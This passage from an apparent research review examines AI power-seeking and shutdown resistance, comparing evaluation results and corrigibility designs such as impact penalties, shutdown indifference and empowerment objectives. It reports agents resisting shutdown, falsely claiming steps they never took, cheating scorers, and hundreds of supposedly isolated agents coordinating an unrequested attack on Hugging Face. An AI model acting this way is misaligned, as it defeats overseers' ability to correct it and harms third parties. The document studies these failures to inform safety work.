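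Alparslan and colleagues used InstrumentalEval, a test that Yufei He and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has 76 written scenarios about behaviours such as evading shutdown, self-copying and deceiving people. The tested model describes what it would do, and another language model scores how clearly the answer shows the behaviour, from 0 to 1. Alparslan and colleagues counted scores of 0.5 or higher as positive. They also had a second model score the same answers.

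| Stage of training | Positive answers | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| After comparisons | 38.2% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 34.2% | 65.8% |
| Step 200 | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| Step 275 | 38.2% | 61.8% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| Final version | 11.8% | 88.2% |

The share of positive answers rose from 25.0% to 38.2% before reinforcement learning began. It then reached 46.1% at step 200 and fell to 11.8% in the final version. Alparslan and colleagues conclude that this kind of reinforcement learning doesn't steadily increase such answers. A larger model from the same family also had a lower share after reinforcement learning (22.4%) than after training on example answers (35.5%).

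The later decline is more convincing than the peak. Each scenario accounts for about 1.3 percentage points, and the versions tested just before and after the peak at step 200 scored 34.2% and 38.2%, so the peak may be partly chance. The judges also agreed least at the peak, on 55.3% of answers. That is not much more than the roughly 50% expected if both had marked 46.1% of answers positive at random. Across all 16 versions, they agreed on an average of 68.75% of answers. They agreed most on the final version, but chance agreement is more likely when nearly all the answers are negative. Two judges who each marked 11.8% of answers positive at random would agree 79% of the time.

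One possible reason for the decline is that gathering resources or resisting shutdown doesn't help a model solve a maths problem, so its rewards would give it little reason to do either. This fits the earlier suggestion that training on tasks that end when the answer is right should do little to produce a general desire for power.

The decline could also have come from a change in what the model wrote rather than in what it would do. One group of scenarios concerns a model that appears aligned for strategic reasons, and a model might stop writing out such reasoning but keep the underlying tendency. The researchers also capped the length of each answer, so if later versions reasoned for longer before describing a plan, the cap would have cut off more of their plans.

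Summerfield and colleagues' objections also apply to InstrumentalEval. One scenario puts a model in charge of a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and asks it to include any steps that people might not immediately notice. A model that suggests something secretive is partly doing what the question asked. Alparslan and colleagues found that the framing of the scenarios didn't explain the change during training, since every version of the model faced the same questions. But the framing could still have affected the overall percentages, so they are a poor guide to how often a deployed agent would seek power.

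### Decisions about the agent itself

Zhang and colleagues tested what agents do when someone leaves them a decision about their own future. In their 142 scenarios, a simulated person asks an agent with tools to, for instance, accept shutdown, hand its work to a replacement or give up access. The researchers counted it as self-preservation when the agent acted to prevent, delay or reverse such a change instead of doing what the person needed. Fifteen models did so in 26.4% of episodes. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two models that took the most shortcuts in the office tasks.

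These rates are much higher than those in the office tasks, partly because the researchers designed the scenarios to create pressure. In some, shutdown meant permanent deletion and nobody would review the agent's decision. The researchers also defined self-preservation broadly, to include arguing openly, stalling, misreporting what the agent had done and blocking the change. Even handing the decision back to the person could count as stalling, although many people would want an agent to check with them before a permanent deletion.

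In 70% of the episodes with self-preservation, the change the person needed didn't happen. In 43%, the agent seemed to comply in the conversation, but a record of its actions showed that it had never taken a step it promised or claimed to have taken. A test based only on what agents wrote would have missed these cases.

The agents resisted most when asked to give up access or computing power, showing self-preservation in 69% of those episodes. This result is the closest to power-seeking, but keeping access is different from trying to get more, and an agent may keep access because its work seems to require it.

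To study the agents' reasons, Zhang and colleagues took 12 of their scenarios and lowered one pressure at a time. When the agent faced restriction instead of deletion, the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the change fell from 24% to 12%. Only this adjustment reduced how often agents cited their own fate, while four others reduced how often they cited the task. The two kinds of stated reason therefore responded to different circumstances, but the reasons an agent gives may not be what caused its behavior.

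In the office tasks, by contrast, a warning of permanent termination made no clear difference. The two results are compatible if the threat matters mainly when an agent can act to prevent it. Most shortcuts in the office tasks helped with the work but would not have prevented termination, whereas the agents in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios were deciding what would happen to themselves.

### What drove the agents in the Hugging Face incident

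METR's *Progress Report* (2026) offers some evidence from agents that were not being tested for power-seeking. It summarizes an assessment of agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, drew on incidents the companies had published in system cards or reported privately, and on cheating in its own tests. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no egregious action by an agent to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios, but it judged that the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

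In July 2026, after that assessment, agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Nobody had asked them to, and many recognized that the attack was outside their task.

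Many of the agents involved had started looking for ways to cheat because their tasks were impossible, though OpenAI hadn't intended them to be. The agents still wanted a passing score, and they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had reached their answers, so they wanted to find out how the scorer worked. On a smaller scale, agents in the office tasks had also taken the most shortcuts when the permitted route was blocked.

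METR used AI agents to classify the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent motive | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
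| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was the scorer in around 60 of the 100, and solutions or records in roughly 30. METR had little time to check these classifications, and agents can leave reasons out of their written reasoning. But METR's earlier assessment found that the most advanced models relied on reasoning in ordinary language to do hard tasks, which makes this written reasoning more informative than an explanation given afterwards.

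The agents' interest in infrastructure and login details matches Bostrom's thesis most closely, because those things are useful for many purposes. METR also found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful. This resembles the preference for flexibility that Kreps described.

The rate of this behaviour depends on which agents are counted. The 700 attackers were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, but most of the others never took part in the exchange of messages. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. The low rates in the office tasks would have been a poor predictor of what these agents did when they had an impossible task, a lot of time and hundreds of other agents to work with.

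Ethical concerns rarely stopped the agents. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and another persuaded a colleague not to contact a researcher under false pretences. METR found only three to six agents that even considered alerting a person.

Some agents agreed to experiments that could end their runs, because the results might help the other agents. This is hard to reconcile with a strong desire to keep running for its own sake, but it isn't clear evidence of generosity either, since several of them believed they had already lost their chance of a passing score.

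None of these tests and incidents yet shows a lasting desire for power. The agents that moved credits did so to finish a task, and those that attacked Hugging Face mostly seem to have done so to get a better score. Such an attack harms its victims just as much as one motivated by a desire for power itself. An agent that had undergone what Hendrycks and colleagues call intrinsification would keep seeking power after its task was over, or on tasks where power was useless. Researchers have barely tested for this in language model agents, and METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

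One of the leading agents in the incident behaved much like an agent with an instrumental goal. It sent other agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs used in its own task. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. Its record ends soon afterwards, though, so it may just have run out of time.

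## Designs that limit or redirect an agent's interest in its own ability

A designer can try to keep an agent from taking resources or control by changing what it cares about or by penalizing it for gaining extra ability, but every known method makes the agent less useful. The table applies five designs to the delivery robot's upgrade, which raises the number of parcels it delivers in a ten-hour shift from 10 to 16.

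| Design | When the robot installs the upgrade | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about the parcel in hand | Never | Six parcels a shift |
| Seeks only the ability its order requires | When the order is for more than 10 parcels | Parcels nobody thought to order |
| Pays a penalty for changing its own ability | When six more parcels outweigh the penalty | Harmless improvements, and all work if the penalty is too high |
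| Doesn't care how long it runs | When the upgrade pays off across the possible lengths of the shift | Work that a longer run would have allowed |
| Tries to preserve people's power | When a faster robot lets people reach more of their possible goals | Some progress on the goals people actually have |

### Caring only about the current task

A robot that cared only about the parcel in its hands would have no reason to spend two hours becoming faster, or to save its map for tomorrow. The owner loses little by this if the jobs are short and separate, but a lot if they require preparation.

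Such a robot could still seek control within a task. The agents that moved another team's computing credits did so to finish a single assignment. The robot might also resist being stopped, since stopping would end the only thing it cares about. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) interrupted seven models during programming and terminal work with requests to shut down, and gave them a tool for checking whether a request was genuine. No model complied in every scenario. Resistance reached 11.7% for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set of tasks. Some agents carried on even after confirming that the request was authorized, and said they were putting unfinished work first. If that was their real reason, limiting their concern to the task would not have prevented this.

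### Seeking only what the task needs

A less drastic design lets the agent gain only as much ability as its task requires. If the depot orders 12 parcels, the robot installs only one upgrade. The owner loses nothing as long as the order includes everything she wants. But an order for "as many parcels as possible" sets no limit, and even a fixed order may not settle whether the robot needs an upgrade. Suppose the depot orders 10 parcels and there is a 5% chance of a breakdown that takes an hour to fix. Without the upgrade, the robot has a 95% chance of filling the order. Whether it needs the upgrade depends on how sure the depot wants to be. An agent that always wants to be surer can justify almost any precaution, as Bostrom's machine did when it kept counting its 32 paperclips.

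AI companies' published rules for their models mostly follow this design. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to pursue self-preservation, avoiding shutdown, or gathering computing power, data, credentials or other resources as ends in themselves. Under a separate rule, they should work within an agreed scope, which can include limits on spending and data access. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model not to seek or keep power in unauthorized ways, and to be willing to refuse power it shouldn't have.

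A ban on pursuing resources for their own sake would not cover an agent that takes credits to finish a job, so the rules about scope and authorization matter more for the behaviour seen so far. However, those rules leave the model to decide what counts as authorized. In the office tasks, written rules made shortcuts much rarer but did not end them.

### A penalty on changes in ability

Instead of relying on the agent's judgement, designers can subtract something from its reward whenever it changes what it is able to do. Turner developed a method of this kind called attainable utility preservation. The designers give the agent its real task and a set of other goals, which can be random. For each of these goals, the agent estimates how well it could do after a given action and how well it could do after waiting one step instead. Its adjusted reward is

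R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, wait)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, wait).

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for action a in state s. Qᵢ is the total future reward the agent could get under the i-th extra goal, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The division keeps the penalty comparable between situations.

Random goals can serve this purpose because many goals depend on the same things. Breaking a vase affects every goal that involves the vase, and spilling paint affects every goal that needs a clean floor. An agent that keeps its ability to achieve random goals will probably also keep its ability to achieve the goal its designers should have given it.

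The penalty counts increases in ability as well as decreases. An agent that expects to be switched off could do nothing afterwards, so disabling the switch would greatly increase its ability compared with waiting. A penalty on decreases alone would not apply to that action.

Suppose action A earns 10 and changes the agent's ability by 6, while action B earns 8 and changes it by 1. Without the division, A scores 10 − 6λ and B scores 8 − λ. Both score 7.6 at λ = 0.4, and B scores higher at any larger λ. Waiting scores 0, so the agent does nothing once λ is above 8.

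Turner suggests that designers start with a high weight λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. In this example, the agent would do B first. But if there were also an action C that earned 1,000 and changed the agent's ability by 100, C would become better than waiting once λ fell below 10, so the agent would do C first. The penalty favours actions that earn a lot for each unit of change, so a large enough reward can make a huge change worthwhile.

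### How the penalty did in tests

Turner first tested the method in five small grid worlds, each with a possible side effect that the ordinary reward did not account for. An ordinary learning agent pushed a crate irretrievably into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off-switch. An agent that used the penalty and planned nine steps ahead avoided the side effects in all five. The standard set-up used 30 random goals, but five were enough.

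Changes to the method brought some of the failures back. When the agent compared each result with the starting state, it interfered with a pallet that was already moving, because it treated any change as something it had caused. When it compared the result with a world in which it had never acted, it rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back to be destroyed. Comparing each action with waiting for one step avoids both problems.

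That comparison can miss delayed effects, though. In one grid world, the agent had two steps to disable its off-switch. A version without a planning model disabled it, because the agent could wait one step and still disable the switch on the next, so acting and waiting looked almost equally good for its other goals. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner used, the measured change for a goal of simply staying on would be 1, while the real change would be 250. Looking further ahead fixed this, but it requires a good model of what will happen.

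In the grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could do nothing more. When the weight λ was above 1, the penalty for reaching the goal was greater than the reward, so the agent never reached it.

Turner then tested the penalty in SafeLife, a larger game in which patterns of cells live and die according to simple rules. The agent earned rewards for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green cells that had nothing to do with its task. On the easiest task, the penalty reduced this damage to 28% of what an ordinary agent caused. On a task with unpredictable new cells, the damage fell to 39%, and the agent earned 11% more reward. On the other two tasks, the damage fell only to 63% and about 75%, and the agent earned less reward on the first of these. When the penalty was weighted heavily, the agent stopped moving.

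These are good results for a method that used a single extra goal in SafeLife and no information about what was worth protecting. But they mostly concern side effects. Only the off-switch test comes close to power-seeking, and Turner doesn't claim to have a reliable way of preventing power-seeking. The penalty would also discourage useful gains in ability. If an upgrade changed the robot's ability by 3 and let it make six more deliveries, the robot would install it only if the penalty's weight were below 2, even if the upgrade was harmless and the owner wanted it.

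### Indifference to how long the agent runs

Thornley (2025) proposes removing a narrower motive, the wish to keep running. The agent should have preferences only between runs of the same length. For example, it prefers a ten-hour run with 16 deliveries to one with 10, but has no preference between any ten-hour run and any three-hour run, however many deliveries each contains.

An agent can lack a preference between two options without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a small improvement to one should make the agent prefer it. But someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Thornley's agent lacks a preference in this way between any two runs of different lengths, however much either is improved.

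In practice, an agent can seldom choose exactly how long it will run, and can only change the odds. Suppose the depot will probably recall the robot at noon, and the robot can block the recall signal, but doing so takes time and means one fewer delivery.

| | Recall at noon | Recall at closing time | Expected deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow recall | 4 deliveries (90% chance) | 10 deliveries (10% chance) | 4.6 |
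| Block the signal | 3 deliveries (10% chance) | 9 deliveries (90% chance) | 8.4 |

A robot that maximizes expected deliveries blocks the recall signal. Thornley's robot compares the options separately for each shift length. Allowing the signal yields 4 deliveries rather than 3 if the shift ends at noon, and 10 rather than 9 if it ends at closing time, so the robot allows it. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions on how it chooses, such an agent never gives anything up just to change how long it is likely to run. The agent doesn't need to approve of shutdown or share its owner's goals.

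The agent can still invest in its own ability. Suppose the depot may recall the robot after three hours or after ten, and the upgrade means one fewer delivery on the short shift but six more on the long one. Thornley's fuller rule weights the result for each shift length and adds them up, using weights that the designers fix in training. The robot installs the upgrade unless the short shift has more than six times the weight of the long one. So this design removes staying switched on as a reason to want speed, money or access, but the agent can still want them for other reasons.

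It can also make an agent reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 later if nobody shuts it down first. Stealing raises the chance of an early shutdown from 1% to 99%. Honest work therefore earns $100 on average and stealing only $3. But the agent compares only runs of the same length, and whether or not it is shut down early, stealing earns a dollar more, so it steals. Thornley answers that people can then shut the agent down and train it to care about not stealing. This is reassuring only if they notice the theft and can undo the harm.

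### Tests of the proposal and the main objection to it

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose at random between run lengths. Their method puts an agent through a series of identical runs that it can't remember, and reduces its reward for choosing a length it has already chosen often. In new grid worlds, the agents varied the length of their runs and, for the lengths they chose, collected 11% to 18% more of the available coins than agents with ordinary training.

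The researchers also trained two small language models on multiple-choice questions about runs of different lengths, and tested whether the models would accept a lower score for each length in exchange for a better chance of a longer run. Training reduced the average probability of doing so from 62% to 30% for Qwen3-8B, and from 42% to 23% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Llama model also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have raised its score for every length, so it had learned something broader than the intended rule. The models also only had to choose an option on a written test, which is much easier than giving up a long project halfway through.

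Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such agents give up the benefits of running longer. In one of Cullen and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press a button for more time and collect a coin worth 4. An agent that wants coins always presses the button and gets 4, while one that is indifferent to length presses it half the time and averages 3. If the second coin were worth 400, the first agent would get 400 and the second would average 201. The loss can grow without limit as the longer run becomes more valuable, although an agent that chooses between two lengths equally often always averages at least half of the best result.

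The higher scores in the grid worlds don't resolve this objection, because the researchers measured success relative to the length the agent had chosen. An agent that took the small coin in a short run received the maximum score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of coins would be closer to the usual meaning of usefulness, but an agent that maximized it would have to prefer longer runs, which is what they want to prevent. Owners could avoid much of the loss by setting the length of a run themselves, but they would still lose some usefulness whenever the agent recognized before they did that a longer run was worthwhile.

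Thorstad also doubts that the loss is necessary. He argues that when people ask an agent to shut down, they give it evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares about what they want will respond to that evidence. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks. This works only if the agent cares enough. Thornley offers his design as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to align an agent fully and to make it averse to resisting shutdown. The disagreement is therefore largely about how likely those failures are.

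The design also gives no guarantee about any agents that the agent builds, as a reply in the online discussion of the study concedes. The agent will build helpers if doing so looks worthwhile for every length of run. Exact copies would share its indifference, but other helpers might resist shutdown, though the agent would have no reason to use resources to hide them.

### A motive to preserve people's power

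All these designs try to weaken something in the agent. Another possibility is to give it a reason to care about what people can do. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an agent whose aim is to increase the number of goals people could reach, without guessing which goals they have. They measure one person's power as

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²,

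where V(g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they tried, and the sum is over all the goals they might have.

Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. If someone can choose either of two delivery times and always gets it, their power is log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. If they can try for any of four times but succeed only half the time, their power is log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. A robot with this aim therefore has a reason to follow people's instructions reliably, since each instruction it follows gives them another goal they can reach.

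Heitzig and Potham also make the agent assume that people expect the worst from it unless it has committed to something better. This assumption, which isn't meant to be realistic, gives the agent a reason to make promises and label its buttons correctly, because people can then plan around what it will do. The agent also chooses better actions more often than worse ones, rather than always choosing the best, to reduce the risk from errors in the measure.

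The agent's own ability is still useful to it, because a faster robot can meet more requests. Heitzig and Potham expect it to protect itself as well as people, but also to accept correction, since the ability to correct it is part of people's power. Whether it would accept correction depends on its model of people. If it judged that a person was about to switch it off by mistake and would lose many options as a result, its aim would give it a reason to object and perhaps to resist.

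An agent that doesn't try to learn what people want will also waste effort on options they will never use. It may refuse to help someone who wants fewer options, such as a smoker who asks it to lock away the cigarettes. The measure can allow for people's limited self-control only if the agent's model of the smoker includes the temptation.

### Whose power counts

An agent that serves one person can reduce what others are able to do. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grid worlds where boxes could block the way. They trained the assistant to increase the user's effective empowerment, meaning how much the user's actions influenced what happened next. Depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds than it would have had with a reference assistant,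 such as one that moved at random.

The assistant harmed the bystander unintentionally because it didn't count the bystander's losses, much as a scheduling program might keep booking the best meeting rooms for one manager. Yang and colleagues proved that the bystander loses overall if the assistant helps the user at the bystander's expense often enough for the losses to exceed any gains it gives the bystander elsewhere. More capable assistants didn't always do more damage, and changing the assistant's objective greatly changed how often the harm occurred in the same worlds. Turner's penalty would not reliably prevent the problem, because it measures the agent's own ability to reach goals, which can stay the same while a bystander's influence shrinks.

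In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (August 2026) set out how an agent should combine the power of many people into one objective. They started from conditions such as treating everyone alike and preferring to give power to those who have less. With the simplest settings, if each person can choose among n outcomes with certainty, the agent tries to minimize the sum of 1/n across people.

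If two people have four options each, the sum is ¼ + ¼ = 0.5. If the agent takes two options from one of them and raises the other to a thousand, the sum rises to ½ + 1/1000 = 0.501, which is worse. No number of options for the second person would make up for the loss, but gains to enough other people could. If six others went from four options to five, the sum would fall by 0.3, more than the 0.25 that the first person's loss adds. So the rule protects people better from losing power to one strong individual than from losing it to a crowd.

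This version would take Yang and colleagues' bystander into account, but it would sometimes help the user less. The case for it is still theoretical. Heitzig and Potham derive the formulas and work through simplified situations, but leave tests at scale to a companion paper.

### Influence and success are different things

An agent that tries to increase people's power will also exploit any gap between power and the way its designers measure it. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compared empowerment, a measure of influence, with Heitzig and Potham's measure, which depends on whether people would reach their goals. They placed a third quantity between the two, called goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about someone's goal by watching what happens.

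They proved that these quantities have a fixed order. Someone who can reliably reach many different goals must reveal a certain amount about which one they are pursuing, and nobody can reveal more than their empowerment allows. The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose a person wants the robot to do one of two jobs, and there are three possible control panels.

| Control panel | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Goals the person can reach |
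|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons that work as labelled | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 |
| Switches for 1,024 patterns of lights, but none for the jobs | 10 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Two buttons wired the wrong way round | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

An assistant that maximized the person's empowerment would install the lights. One that maximized goal revelation would rate the working and crossed buttons equally, as long as the person kept pressing the button with the right label. Only the measure based on reaching goals identifies the panel that works.

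These panels are extreme cases, but the measures also disagreed in randomly generated environments that excluded both kinds of failure. Their scores were correlated, but they agreed on the best situation only about half the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't recommend any of them as a safe objective by itself. Even the measure based on reaching goals requires someone to list the goals that count, and an agent that could influence the list might fill it with things people can already do.
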